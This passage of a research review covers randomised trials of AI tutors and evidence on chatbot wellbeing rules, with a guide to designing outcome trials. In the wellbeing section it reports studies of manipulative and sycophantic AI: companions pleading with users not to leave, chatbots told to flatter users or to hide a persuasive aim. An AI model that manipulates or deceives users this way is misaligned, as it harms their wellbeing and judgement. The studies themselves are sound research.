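The Harvard tutor also presented new material, so using it was the lesson, whereas students had to seek Khanmigo's help with exercises. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that current AI is better at introducing material than at work that depends on knowing about the student, such as what they have already learned in class. As a homework assistant, the tutor was showing promise on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

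### LearnLM with a human checking each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) measured both the quality of a tutor's replies and what students learned. Researchers at Google and the British maths platform Eedi ran the trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025. They used LearnLM, Google's model trained to follow teaching instructions, and told it to help students find their own mistakes by asking Socratic questions.

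Eedi's lessons consist of short units of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform responded in one of three ways, chosen at random. Some students always got a written hint about their mistake. The others got a chat each time, with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor read every LearnLM draft and could send, edit or replace it.

The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or with only one or two characters altered, usually to remove or change an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. On learning, the results were:

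| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on at least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to an unaided test, because students answered that question before getting any more help. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over the human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead of 10 points over written hints is much more certain. Both leads come from a single multiple-choice question on a related topic, answered soon after the chat, so they are weak evidence about lasting knowledge.

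The approval rate alone wouldn't have predicted this ranking. Human tutors working alone presumably approved of everything they wrote, but their students did no better on the next unit than students tutored by LearnLM, and may have done worse.

Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. This was the reason for 44.3% of the edits, and it affected about one in nine of all drafts. LearnLM would ask a student who had found the right answer to explain it more deeply, and the student would want to leave. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question, so the tutor had to override the model.

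LearnLM was following its instructions at those moments, and the human tutors stepped in because following them had stopped being useful. The trial measured learning gains from conversations that the tutors had edited. If a school removed the tutors, LearnLM might follow its Socratic instructions more consistently but teach less well. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* therefore go too far in suggesting the trial showed that AI is a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

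### Tutor CoPilot

Stanford researchers built Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that advises human tutors but doesn't talk to students itself. During a chat-based maths lesson, it offers the tutor three possible replies to the student. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for new ones or ignore them all. In a trial from March to May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary school students to tutors with or without the system.

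According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative, students whose tutors could use suggestions from Tutor CoPilot were four percentage points more likely to master the topic of their lesson. The gain was up to nine points among students of less experienced or lower-rated tutors.

The researchers also found that tutors with the system were 10 percentage points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while the others relied more on generic encouragement. The system changed the teaching as intended and students learned more, a pattern the Help Tutor's designers had hoped for but didn't get. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations caused the gain, since the suggestions could have improved the lessons in other ways, but it is a good candidate for a developer to test separately.

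### When students don't log on

Carly Robinson and colleagues at Stanford set out to test whether children would benefit more from an AI literacy tutor if they had human support. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes their 2026 study in two high-poverty school districts. Elementary school children were supposed to use the tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to work with a helper who could encourage them and fix technical problems. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students who read well in the other.

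| Average use per week | Working alone | With a helper |
|---|---|---|
| After-school programme | About 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| During class | A little over 5 minutes | Almost 10 minutes |

Many children didn't log on in most weeks. Those who did were more likely to be doing well already. The two groups' reading scores didn't differ meaningfully. The study can't show whether the tutor teaches reading, because it had no group without the tutor and, as Robinson told Chalkbeat, the children never used it nearly enough to find out.

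The reasons for the low use are unknown. Children may have found the tutor dull, or their teachers may have had better plans for the time. In the second case, the children would have lost nothing, but the licence fee would still have been wasted.

### Why the results differ

| Tutor | Compared with | What starts the conversation | Length of trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The student asks for help | Two school years | 0.06 SD better per year |
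| Maryland's assistant | The same or similar courses without it | The student asks a question | One semester | Grades 0.37 SD lower in matched sections; cause disputed |
| Harvard's physics tutor | An active-learning class | The lesson takes place through the tutor | Two lessons | About twice the gain on an immediate test |
| LearnLM, checked by humans | Human tutors | The platform opens a chat after a mistake | About two months | 5.5 points better on the next unit, but uncertain |
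| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutors without it | A human tutor is already teaching | About three months | 4 points more likely to master the topic |
| Literacy tutor | The same tutor without a helper | The child has to log on | One school year | No meaningful difference in reading |

The clearest divide among these trials is whether students have to ask for tutoring. The three most positive results all come from tutoring that students receive without asking. Oreopoulos and Low note that struggling students are the least likely to ask for help unprompted. A tutor that waits to be asked may therefore miss the students who need it most.

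However, starting the conversation for the student isn't enough by itself. NUMI's tutor, which also stepped in after mistakes, produced only a small and uncertain gain a week later. Children can also ignore a conversation they didn't start. Many students answered Khanmigo's frequent questions with just a number or "idk".

Supervision affects some kinds of engagement more than others. The Tennessee sessions were compulsory, with a teacher in the room, and students practised for about half an hour a week, which only about 5% of students do on many platforms. But the teachers supervised the practice, not the chats, and students mostly practised without chatting. In the LearnLM trial, a human read each message as it went out and could tell when a student was losing patience.

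Teachers can also raise use by setting the work themselves. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor, which was available to about 6,000 middle school students in Arizona in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is more use than most such products get, but only 6% reached half an hour a week. The students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. Use was not randomised, so the difference may only reflect motivation.

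The length of a trial matters partly because a physics student who is curious about an AI tutor for one lesson may be much less so by the thirtieth. Short trials also tend to use tests closely aligned with the lessons, unlike the broad standardised test in Tennessee. But length can't be the whole explanation. *One Click Away* cites a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools of Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp. Students used it in two school sessions a week, and their scores grew by about 0.36 SD more than other students' did. That is several times the effect in Tennessee, perhaps because the other students had a weaker alternative or because the sessions were built around conversation with the tutor.

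As in the trials of instructions, how large an effect appears depends on the comparison group. LearnLM had a larger lead over written hints than over human tutors. The first comparison would be more relevant to a school without tutors, and the second to a school that already employs them.

No trial has yet separated these explanations by giving students the same tutor for a school year and varying only who starts the conversation. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo so that it takes part in students' practice automatically. Khan says that all its partner districts will use the new version this school year, which would leave none on the old version for comparison.

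## Outcome evidence on chatbot rules meant to protect wellbeing

Many people talk to chatbots for company or comfort, and developers and lawmakers have written rules to protect them. Under the four most common rules, a chatbot should remind users to take breaks, remind them that it isn't human, refer people in crisis to help, and discourage emotional reliance on it. Researchers know much less about whether these rules work than about whether tutoring rules do. Careful experiments on telling users that a chatbot is an AI have had discouraging results. For break reminders and crisis referrals, there is hardly any evidence beyond whether chatbots follow the rules.

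Two American states have made some of these rules law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025.

| Rule | Who requires it | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a break | California, for users the operator knows are minors; OpenAI, for ChatGPT | A reminder at least every three hours (California) or during long sessions (OpenAI) |
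| Say that the chatbot isn't human | New York, for all users; California, for known minors and wherever a reasonable person would be misled | A clear notice; in New York, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| Refer people to crisis help | California, New York and OpenAI | A working protocol, and a referral when a user mentions suicide or self-harm |
| Discourage emotional reliance | OpenAI; neither state | A grader judges that the reply fits the company's policy |

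### Reminders to take a break

A break reminder should help people stop before chatting cuts into sleep, work or time with friends. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the aim as "Keeping you in control of your time" and shows the pop-up that appears in long sessions. The pop-up contains a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button clearly ends the session. Users might press either one just to close the box, so OpenAI could learn little from the clicks about whether anyone took a break.

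OpenAI announced its break reminders without any figures on whether users stopped chatting or felt better as a result. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of break reminders for chatbot users, so operators can show only that the reminders are displayed.

California's three-hour interval between reminders is also very long. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour before school, an hour after it and two hours at night might never see one. Attachment can develop with much less use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI for five to ten minutes each weekday. Over four weeks, participants became sadder when conversations ended, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

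A companion's replies may counteract break reminders. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some got a reply such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" An app could show every break reminder on schedule while its companion pressed anyone who took the advice to stay. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators left that duty out of the final law.

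### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

One purpose of this notice is honesty. Developers owe users the truth whatever its effect on them, so testing this purpose only requires checking that the notice appears and that people understand it. Supporters also expect the notice to change how people feel and behave, which is a claim about outcomes. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. The state's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

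Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested what such a notice does. They asked 2,610 adults to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to take the user's side. In earlier experiments, this kind of flattery, or sycophancy, had made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with having no banner:

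| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning that this harms relationships and wellbeing | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Only the two falls in trust are statistically significant. The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The stronger warnings made people a little more suspicious of the chatbot and less inclined to return to it, but had no clear effect on what they thought of their own behaviour. A developer who surveyed users about trust would have concluded that the warnings worked. The experiment can't quite rule out a small benefit, since the margin of error for the strongest warning includes a fall of 0.20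 SD in people's belief that they were right.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a similar notice would reduce political persuasion, just before the European Union began requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label had little chance of reducing persuasion because 98–99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

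A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. People apparently resisted more when they learned something new. But Ibrahim and colleagues' stronger warnings also contained new information and didn't noticeably weaken the effect of the flattery. Praise may be harder to discount than a political argument because it concerns how users see themselves. None of the warnings made people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot, either.

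Neither experiment tested New York's notice the way Bores expects it to work. Bores accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, and hopes the interruption will help. Both experiments used banners that stayed on the screen during a short conversation, and neither measured attachment. We don't know how a lonely person would react to the fiftieth such notice from a companion they have had for six months.

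Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue in an opinion paper that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Someone who turns to a companion because nobody else is available may find it painful to hear every three hours that it isn't a person. Reminders could also lead people to confide more, since they may find it easier to open up to a machine, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

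The two researchers offer arguments rather than trial results, and they don't want to abolish reminders. They think reminders can be useful in some contexts if developers word and time them carefully. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best. Lawmakers have required reminders before anyone has done that research.

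### Referral to crisis help

A crisis referral is meant to connect a person who is thinking of suicide with someone who can help. California and New York both require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that includes these referrals. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) gives the 988 crisis hotline as an example.

From July 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report how many crisis service referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. State law bars them from including anything else, so the reports won't show how many people contacted a crisis service or whether it helped them.

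The number of notices will be hard to interpret even as a measure of how many users are in danger. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 who are at risk and about 1,000 who aren't, so nearly nine in ten notices would go to people who didn't need them. A developer might reasonably accept that many false alarms, since an unnecessary hotline number probably does little harm. But if the number of notices doubled the next year, nobody could tell from that alone whether more people were in danger or the detector had become more sensitive.

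There doesn't appear to be a published trial of whether people follow a chatbot's crisis referral, so here too the evidence is about compliance alone. The closest evidence on how people use a chatbot's advice about seeking help comes from general medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

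| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and were more likely to name a relevant condition. The models contained the relevant information, but participants' final answers left out much of it.

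The transcripts show some of what went wrong. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, but users often didn't include it in their answers. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A grader who checked only whether replies told users to call for help would have passed one that recommended calling part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

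Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the users. These simulated users got better results than real users, with less variation, and their scores were only weakly related to real users' scores. A model's score on medical exam questions about a topic was also largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the model. OpenAI's newer crisis tests also rely on simulated users, so they may also be a poor guide to results with real users.

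The study's participants were acting, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. The models were much weaker than current ones, and a newer model might ask for the missing details. Even if it did, people might still not follow its advice, and someone in a suicidal crisis may find following it especially hard.

### Discouraging emotional reliance

OpenAI's rules tell ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems to have become attached to it at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In one example, a user prefers talking to AIs, and the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The October 2025 model scored 97% for compliance with this rule, but OpenAI has not shown that users who got such replies later saw more of their friends.

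Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give some users a chatbot with this instruction and others the same chatbot without it. Kirk and colleagues came fairly close. They adjusted a model's friendliness with a "steering vector", which changes the model's internal activity directly and is harder for users to override than a written instruction. They randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. On 100-point scales, people with the friendlier versions felt 10 points more understood than those with the colder ones, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

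A developer could therefore expect users to be less attached to a cooler chatbot, unless the original was very friendly. Attachment peaked with the moderately friendly versions, and the friendliest ones put people off. A developer who toned down a gushing companion to comply with a rule against excessive warmth might make users more attached to it.

Attachment doesn't seem to have come with much benefit in this trial, though less of it isn't necessarily better, since people get attached to good friends too. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of regular conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychosocial health. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who chose between versions on users' first impressions would overestimate how much people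 would like the friendly one a month later.

In a four-week trial from 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Compared with open-ended chat, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence, so a rule that kept a chatbot off personal subjects could make those users more dependent.

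Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign people to chat more or less, so this isn't strong evidence for discouraging heavy use. Lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

A larger French trial did include a control group, which carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked the other group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with the control group, the AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the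 trial covered 12,365 adults and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations might prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

The trial took place after OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection, and many participants presumably chose ChatGPT. The rule evidently didn't prevent the average harm, but it may have reduced it. Most participants may also never have shown the signs of attachment that trigger the rule.

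Other trials found no such harm, or even a benefit:

- De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that companions eased loneliness over short periods.
- In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used the companion app Replika or played word games for 21 days, and Replika had no overall effect on their social health.
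- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 students who spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

These results don't contradict one another, because the comparisons differ too much. An evening with Replika may be no worse than an evening of word games and still be worse than dinner with a friend. The student trial offers some support for the idea behind the reliance rule, because contact with a person, even a stranger, helped in a way that the chatbot didn't. But the researchers provided the stranger, while users whose chatbot tells them to talk to people have to find those people themselves.

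A rule that has chatbots suggest calling a friend could fail the people it most needs to help. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that, among people with small social networks, those who sought emotional support from companions tended to have lower wellbeing. The link may run in either direction, but such a person may have no friend to call, and could also take the suggestion as a rejection. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how people used to a companion's affection could suffer when its behaviour changed. A new rule that makes a companion more distant is such a change, and may affect existing users quite differently from new ones.

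### Why wellbeing is harder to test than learning

A maths exam is marked against an answer key, regardless of how students feel about the subject, but researchers who study wellbeing mostly have to ask people how they feel. Satisfaction with the chatbot is a poor measure of wellbeing, since the French participants enjoyed their conversations while becoming lonelier. Loneliness questionnaires are better, but knowing that a trial is about chatbots and loneliness may affect how people answer. Fréget, Reshef and Senik plan to study both subjective and objective loneliness (*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, 2026). Counting dinners eaten alone is a sensible check, although it still relies on participants to report them honestly.

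A wellbeing rule can also change what users report without changing the outcome it is meant to improve. If a chatbot tells its users every day how much friends matter, some may exaggerate how often they see theirs. Others may notice their loneliness for the first time and report more of it, even though their lives haven't changed. A tutor can't raise exam scores in this way, because the scores don't depend on what students report about themselves.

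There is also no agreed test of whether these rules protect wellbeing. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict any later change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Depending on the measure, a developer could cite the same study as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness or that loneliness leads people to use chatbots.

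Dependence is even harder to define. Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended, while OpenAI looks for attachment that damages the rest of a person's life. *From Reliance to Overreliance* associates dependence with turning to a companion more and more for reassurance or help with personal difficulties, but someone could turn to a sister or a therapist in the same way without anyone worrying. A rule might therefore reduce dependence by one of these measures but not by another, and researchers have no equivalent of a maths syllabus for deciding which measure is right.

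The most serious harms, such as suicide, are too rare for any of these trials to detect. Their rarity also makes them hard to count in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures conversations related to such harms can greatly change the figures it reports. If the company changed its detector and its rules in the same month, it would struggle to tell whether a drop in the figures came from a safer chatbot or from the new detector.

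Ethics also limits the research. Researchers can let half a class use a tutor that gives away answers, because extra lessons can help any students who fall behind, but they can't withhold a crisis line from half of the people who say they want to die. Bean and colleagues avoided this sort of problem by using imaginary patients, but their participants had nothing at stake. Researchers could instead compare two wordings of a referral, or offers of help at two points in the conversation, and leave nobody unprotected. That would show which version works better, but not how much good either one does.

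## Designing an outcome test for an instructed behaviour

A developer can find out whether a rule has its intended effect by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that follows the rule or one that doesn't. Usage data can't replace such a trial. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that AI systems produce plenty of data on engagement and technical performance, but these data alone can't show whether a programme improves people's lives.

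The steps below use the example of a developer who has an LLM maths tutor and is considering the rule "Don't give the answer. Offer one hint at a time." The steps also apply to rules about wellbeing, although their outcomes are harder to measure.

### Writing down the intended effect

The developer should start by writing down what the rule is meant to change, for whom, by when and compared with what. "The rule will help students learn" is too vague to test. A better version is "Four weeks after a unit ends, students whose tutor withholds answers will score higher on a paper test than students whose tutor gives answers on request." The developer should also note who is expected to gain most, who might lose, and what students have to do for the rule to work, such as trying a step again after a hint.

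The statement should also specify the smallest benefit that would make the rule worth keeping. A rule that irritates students might have to raise scores by 0.1 SD, while a harmless one could be worth keeping for less. This minimum benefit determines how many students the trial needs.

### Changing only the instruction

Both groups should use the same model, interface and course materials, and their tutors' instructions should differ only in the rule being tested. For example, teachers' notes should go to both groups' tutors or to neither. In the Turkish trial, only one group's tutor received them.

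Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated a single feature in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They gave high school students in Taipei a five-month Python course with an LLM tutor that withheld answers until students had made a real effort. They randomly assigned students, with equal probability, to practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard or in an order that an algorithm adapted to each student. Everything else, including the tutor, was the same. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without digital devices.

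A developer can test two rules at once with a factorial design, as the NUMI researchers did, or add a group for each version of the instructions. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial of the second kind, with 1,525 students at ten UK schools. Two of its four groups have an AI tutor with the same teaching instructions, but in one group the tutor also gets information about the student. A human tutor checks every message in both groups. This is sensible for safety, but it may hide a real difference between the two versions if the human tutors correct the worse drafts.

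The developer also has to choose whether to randomise conversations, students or whole classes. Randomising conversations would give every student a mixture of both tutors, so a later exam couldn't separate the tutors' effects. Randomising students avoids this, but if classmates can pass on answers from the less strict tutor, it's safer to randomise classes, which takes many more students.

### How many students the trial needs

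For two equal groups of individually randomised students, the usual formula is:

*n* per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, adding 0.84 raises the chance of such a result to 80%, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

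Detecting 0.2 SD takes 392 students per group. Detecting 0.06 SD, the yearly gain in the Khanmigo trial, takes about 4,360.

Classmates share a teacher and often a similar background, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 students from different classes. If the developer randomises classes, the sample has to grow by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of students per class and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and *ρ* = 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6.

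| True effect | Students per group, randomised individually | Students per group, randomised in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 | About 1,800 (72 classes) |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | About 7,200 (290 classes) |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | About 20,100 (800 classes) |

Good planning can reduce these numbers a lot, for example by comparing classes only with similar classes. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* is the analysis plan for a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Google feature that leads students through a topic step by step. The intraclass correlation was 0.35 across all classrooms but only about 0.07 among classrooms in the same school and grade. By randomising within each school and grade, the researchers expected to detect an effect as small as 0.257 SD with 48 classrooms. Without that step, the formulas above give a minimum detectable effect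 of about 0.49 SD for the same classrooms.

Testing students before the trial also helps, because researchers can then subtract initial differences between them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (2026), the analysis plan for the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low estimated that earlier scores and other known characteristics explained 58% of the variation in later scores. A pre-test that explained as much would reduce the required sample from 4,360 students per group to about 1,830.

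A trial that is too small can exaggerate an effect as well as miss one. The margin of error in the Sierra Leone trial was about 0.23 SD, so a smaller estimate couldn't have been statistically significant, even if the effect was real. The trial's estimate was 0.258 SD, and estimates that only just reach significance in a small trial tend to shrink when someone repeats it.

### Logging the tutor's behaviour and the students' responses

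The logs should record which instructions and model version each student's tutor had, whether each reply followed the rule, and what the student did next. They should also include students who never opened the tutor. Graders should check both groups' conversations without knowing which group each conversation came from.

Checking compliance in the comparison group matters because a model may withhold many answers without being told to. The logs can also help to show where in the chain a failure occurred:

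| What the trial finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The two tutors behaved much alike | The instruction barely changed the model |
| The tutors differed, but students behaved alike | Students ignored the hints or got round them |
| Students behaved differently, but scores were alike | The new behaviour doesn't help, or the trial was too small |
| Scores differed, but students behaved alike | The rule works in a way the logs miss, or the result is due to chance |

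*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI's report on the Sierra Leone trial, found that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Students mostly sought answers in only 5% of conversations. But the comparison classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini, so the trial can't show whether Gemini would have taught worse without its instructions to guide students.

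### The complier effect

A rule changes the tutor's behaviour in only some conversations. Suppose that, without the rule, the tutor withholds the answer from 20% of students who ask for it, and with the rule, from 80%. Suppose too that the rule raises average scores by 0.03 SD. The complier effect is the estimated effect on the students for whom the rule changed what the tutor did:

complier effect = difference in outcome ÷ difference in behaviour = 0.03 ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05 SD

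The intention-to-treat effect of 0.03 SD is the gain from adopting the rule as it stands. The 0.05 SD figure helps to estimate the further gain from better compliance. If the remaining students would respond in the same way, raising compliance from 80% to 100% would add 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01 SD.

The calculation assumes that the instruction never makes the tutor less likely to withhold an answer. It also assumes that the instruction affects scores only by making the tutor withhold answers, which is much harder to guarantee with a language model. A model told not to give answers may also become curt or more encouraging, or write longer replies.

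Suppose the new instruction makes the tutor friendlier with everyone, and friendliness alone raises scores by 0.03 SD. That would account for the whole observed gain, so withholding answers would have no effect. If the instruction instead makes the tutor curt, and curtness lowers scores by 0.03 SD, withholding answers must have added 0.06 SD to produce the same gain. The effect on compliers would then be 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 0.10 SD. The same trial result is therefore compatible with a complier effect of 0, 0.10 or, if tone has no effect, 0.05 SD.

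Grading the tone of both tutors would reveal an obvious difference. A better check would be to add a third group whose tutor has the new tone but not the rule. The intention-to-treat effect doesn't depend on either check, because it includes all the effects of the instruction, even those that come from the change in tone.

Published trials have the same difficulty. Oreopoulos and Low describe their planned complier effect as "a bundle" that includes any changes in teaching that came with the software, and warn against reading it as the effect of the platform alone. Google and Fab AI report that students who completed 12 hours of Guided Learning gained 0.380 SD. That is roughly the overall effect divided by 0.69, the proportion of students who reached 12 hours, a calculation that assumes the other students gained nothing. They also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, but at that rate 12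 hours would add only about 0.19 SD.

### Measuring later, without the tutor

The main outcome should be students' scores on an unaided test, given long enough after practice for them to have forgotten what they only half learned. A few weeks is a reasonable delay for a unit of maths. An extra test straight after practice would show whether an early benefit fades. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested undergraduates immediately and again after a week. Access to AI raised scores by 0.25 SD, and the gain remained at the second test.

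Someone other than the developer should write and mark the test. In Sierra Leone, the assessment company Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. For a wellbeing rule, an outside team could survey users by email a month later, so that users aren't reporting on their friendships to the chatbot that has been encouraging those friendships.

The developer also has to test students who gave up on the tutor. If many weak students leave the group with the rule and never take the test, that group's average will rise even though nobody learned more. Fab AI planned to estimate a range for the effect if the share of students with test results differed between the groups by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers would calculate the effect twice, each time removing enough students from the group with more results to even up the shares. They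 would remove the highest scorers for the first calculation and the lowest scorers for the second.

Chung and colleagues' main result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, because the researchers excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some others. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, which makes it less likely that dropout biased the comparison. The main result is still weak evidence about students who quit.

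### Registering the analysis

Researchers who can choose among many outcomes, subgroups and ways of handling missing data will usually find a result that looks like a success. To prevent this, before seeing any results, they can publish a plan that names the main outcome, the main calculation and the rules for excluding students.

AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), an entry in a public register of economics trials, shows that the Khanmigo trial was registered before it began, with maths and English scores as the main outcomes. But the detailed analysis plan dates from May 2026, when results from four of the trial's five terms were already in, and it names two maths tests and leaves out English. There may be a good reason for leaving out English, since the final programme took place in maths sessions. Oreopoulos and Low also say they calculated the trial's precision without comparing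 the groups. Even so, readers have to trust the researchers more than they would if the plan had been written before the first term.

The developer should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is, and write down beforehand what it would do in response to each possible result. For example, it might keep the rule if scores rise by at least 0.05 SD and drop it if they fall. The plan should also cover inconclusive results, because they are common.

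### Harmed subgroups and displaced activity

A rule that helps on average may still harm some groups, such as beginners, so the plan should name groups to check. It should name only a few, because each extra check raises the chance of a false positive. If a rule has no effect on anyone and the developer checks ten independent subgroups at the 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant effect.

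Comparing subgroups also takes more students than most trials have. The developer needs about 1,570 students per group to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between the rule's effects on two equal halves of the class, four times as many as for an average effect of 0.2 SD. In Taipei, the adaptive order raised beginners' scores by 0.215 SD and made almost no difference to students who already knew some Python. But a rough calculation from the published figures gives about a 13% probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large.

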